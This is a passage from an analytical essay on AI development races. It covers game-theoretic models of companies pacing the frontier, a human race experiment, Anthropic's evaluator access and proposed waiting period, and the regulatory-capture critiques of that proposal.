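| 5 | 12.0 | 9.5 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 12.7 | 8.6 | No level is enough |

If a company could detect immediately that its rival was racing, it would lose nothing by pacing first. With a five-year delay, it would need to be quite confident in its rival to pace first, and with a ten-year delay, even complete confidence would not be enough. Over most of this range, verification and trust can substitute for each other. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside a company, such as METR, could shorten the delay by revealing the company's progress before it releases a model.

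### What the model leaves out

The companies in the model ignore any harm to the public, so they slow down later than the public would want. They race at a hazard of 0.01 a year, although few people would accept a 1 per cent annual chance of catastrophe. The hazard needed to make them slow down rises with the value of speed. If racing raised profits by 0.4 a year instead of 0.04, and the companies discounted the future heavily enough for the formulas to apply, pacing would be better for them only above a hazard of 0.2, or roughly an 18 per cent chance of disaster per year. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that cared about the wider losses would find it easier to slow down.

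A slowdown can also come too late. If the companies are already far above the safety threshold, they have to wait a long time for the threshold to catch up, and they stay in danger and don't grow while they wait. In the example with a hazard of 0.03, two equally advanced companies prefer to keep racing once they are about 1.3 years of full-speed progress above the threshold.

Nobody knows how far real models are above such a threshold, or whether a single threshold describes safety well. Real companies also disagree about the hazard. If one executive puts it at 0.01 and another at 0.03, the first will want to race even if the second is willing to pace. And the model has only two companies, while Amodei's plan would have to hold among at least four, plus any Chinese developers close behind.

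### Earlier models of AI races

Economists and philosophers had been modelling AI races for about a decade. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman describe several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team decides once how much safety to sacrifice for speed, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. More teams and greater hostility between them can increase the danger, especially when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill.

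Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows its rivals are close behind has more reason to cut corners, and in this model it chooses only once, so it cannot respond later to what they do. In Fudenberg and Koh's newer model, companies can respond, so information deters cheating instead. What the companies learn probably matters too. Evaluators who confirm that a developer is keeping to an agreed pace, but don't reveal how its best model works, could reassure rivals without alarming them.

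In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield used the theory of cooperation to argue that AI companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other, gain more from joint success, lose more from joint failure, lose less when a partner cheats and gain less by cheating themselves. Trust is only one of these five conditions. Evaluators could improve at least three of them, because detecting cheating early reduces both the cheat's gain and the victim's loss.

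A paper by The Anh Han and colleagues, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), suggests a compromise between pledges and regulation. In their model, unlike in the White House accord, developers choose whether to promise to work safely, and only those who break their promise are punished. Punishing every risky developer could stop some innovation worth the risk. But when the risk is catastrophic, a single developer that never promised anything could still cause the disaster.

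### An experiment with falling behind

Han later tested some of these ideas on real people. In a July study, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants for a race of at least five rounds. After that, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. In every round, players chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff.

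Players who won or tied could suffer a setback, and the chance of one grew with their share of Unsafe choices. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60 per cent group who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of a setback.

The researchers had predicted, in a plan registered beforehand, that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but players chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum was 60 or 90 per cent. Players' general attitude to risk, which the researchers had measured separately, did not predict their choices either.

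Fernández Domingos and Han then analysed 2,888 later choices by 338 participants. In the fullest analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if their opponent had just done so, which resembles the conditional cooperation in public goods games. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to do so later. These results suggest that one visible act of carelessness can start a race, and that a cautious start might help to prevent one.

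The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. Among pairs who had both just played Safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern disappeared or reversed. These findings were also exploratory. The researchers looked for them after their predictions had failed, so they should be replicated before anyone relies on them.

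In the game, the setback hits only the player who took the risk, whereas in a real AI catastrophe a careful company would suffer along with a careless one. Shared harm could make players more cautious, since they have more to lose from a race, or less cautious, since their own caution no longer protects them.

### What Anthropic has done since September

Anthropic has taken the most detailed steps so far. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. It said that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Six METR employees received access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

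Their first results show how hard it would be to enforce a speed limit. METR found that much of the confidential evidence on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about them. If people with inside access cannot measure a company's speed precisely, its rivals cannot either. Rivals could more easily check a simple rule, such as a ban on using a new model for certain work before a certain date.

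Amodei proposed such a rule on 30 November. The second essay outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement and a slower pace at the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period during which a developer may not use a new frontier model to improve future ones. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but that Anthropic itself will wait only 14. Anthropic may lengthen its waiting period later.

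Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer inadequate almost beyond words. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that the decisive phase of self-improvement would take six generations of models. Waiting 14 days per generation would then add at most 84 days, and probably less, because staff could keep using the previous model. Waiting 60 to 90 days would add up to 360 to 540 days, which is at least close to the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for.

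The gap between 14 days and 60 would make sense if Anthropic cannot count on its rivals to wait too. A company that waits alone falls behind, so Anthropic offers a short delay and asks for a law that would impose a longer one on everybody. Amodei still describes the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which responsible practices attract talent and competitors copy them. He admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that this trade-off is a good one. He argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into a faster race towards safety standards that are still far too low.

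Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company had used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems. By Kydd's test, a signal is convincing only if sending it would hurt an insincere company more than a sincere one. The delay came at an awkward time, since Anthropic had just sold shares to the public and their price had briefly fallen below the offer price. But a company whose model was not ready could have announced the same delay, so rivals cannot learn much from it unless the evaluators confirm the reason.

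### Does a slowdown protect the leading companies?

Critics suspect that the leading AI companies want to slow down because they are ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace. Karpf's main question is whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Berkowitz reports that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

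A company can be sincerely worried and still profit from the remedy it proposes, so it is more useful to examine the proposal's terms than the company's motives. If every company has to move at the same speed, the leader keeps its lead. Requirements for audits and resident evaluators also burden small companies more than large ones, unless the law exempts small developers. But Anthropic's waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier, so it holds back the leader while others catch up. Fudenberg and Koh's version of pacing also has a leader at or slightly above the safety threshold slow down until its rival catches up.

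A waiting period for frontier models is therefore easier to defend than a common speed limit, at least against the charge of protecting incumbents. But the burden falls most heavily on the company with the most to lose, which may be why Anthropic has volunteered to wait only two weeks. The leading companies could try to answer Sacks by agreeing among themselves to wait longer, but that agreement would give the plaintiffs in the antitrust suit better evidence than a few social media posts.
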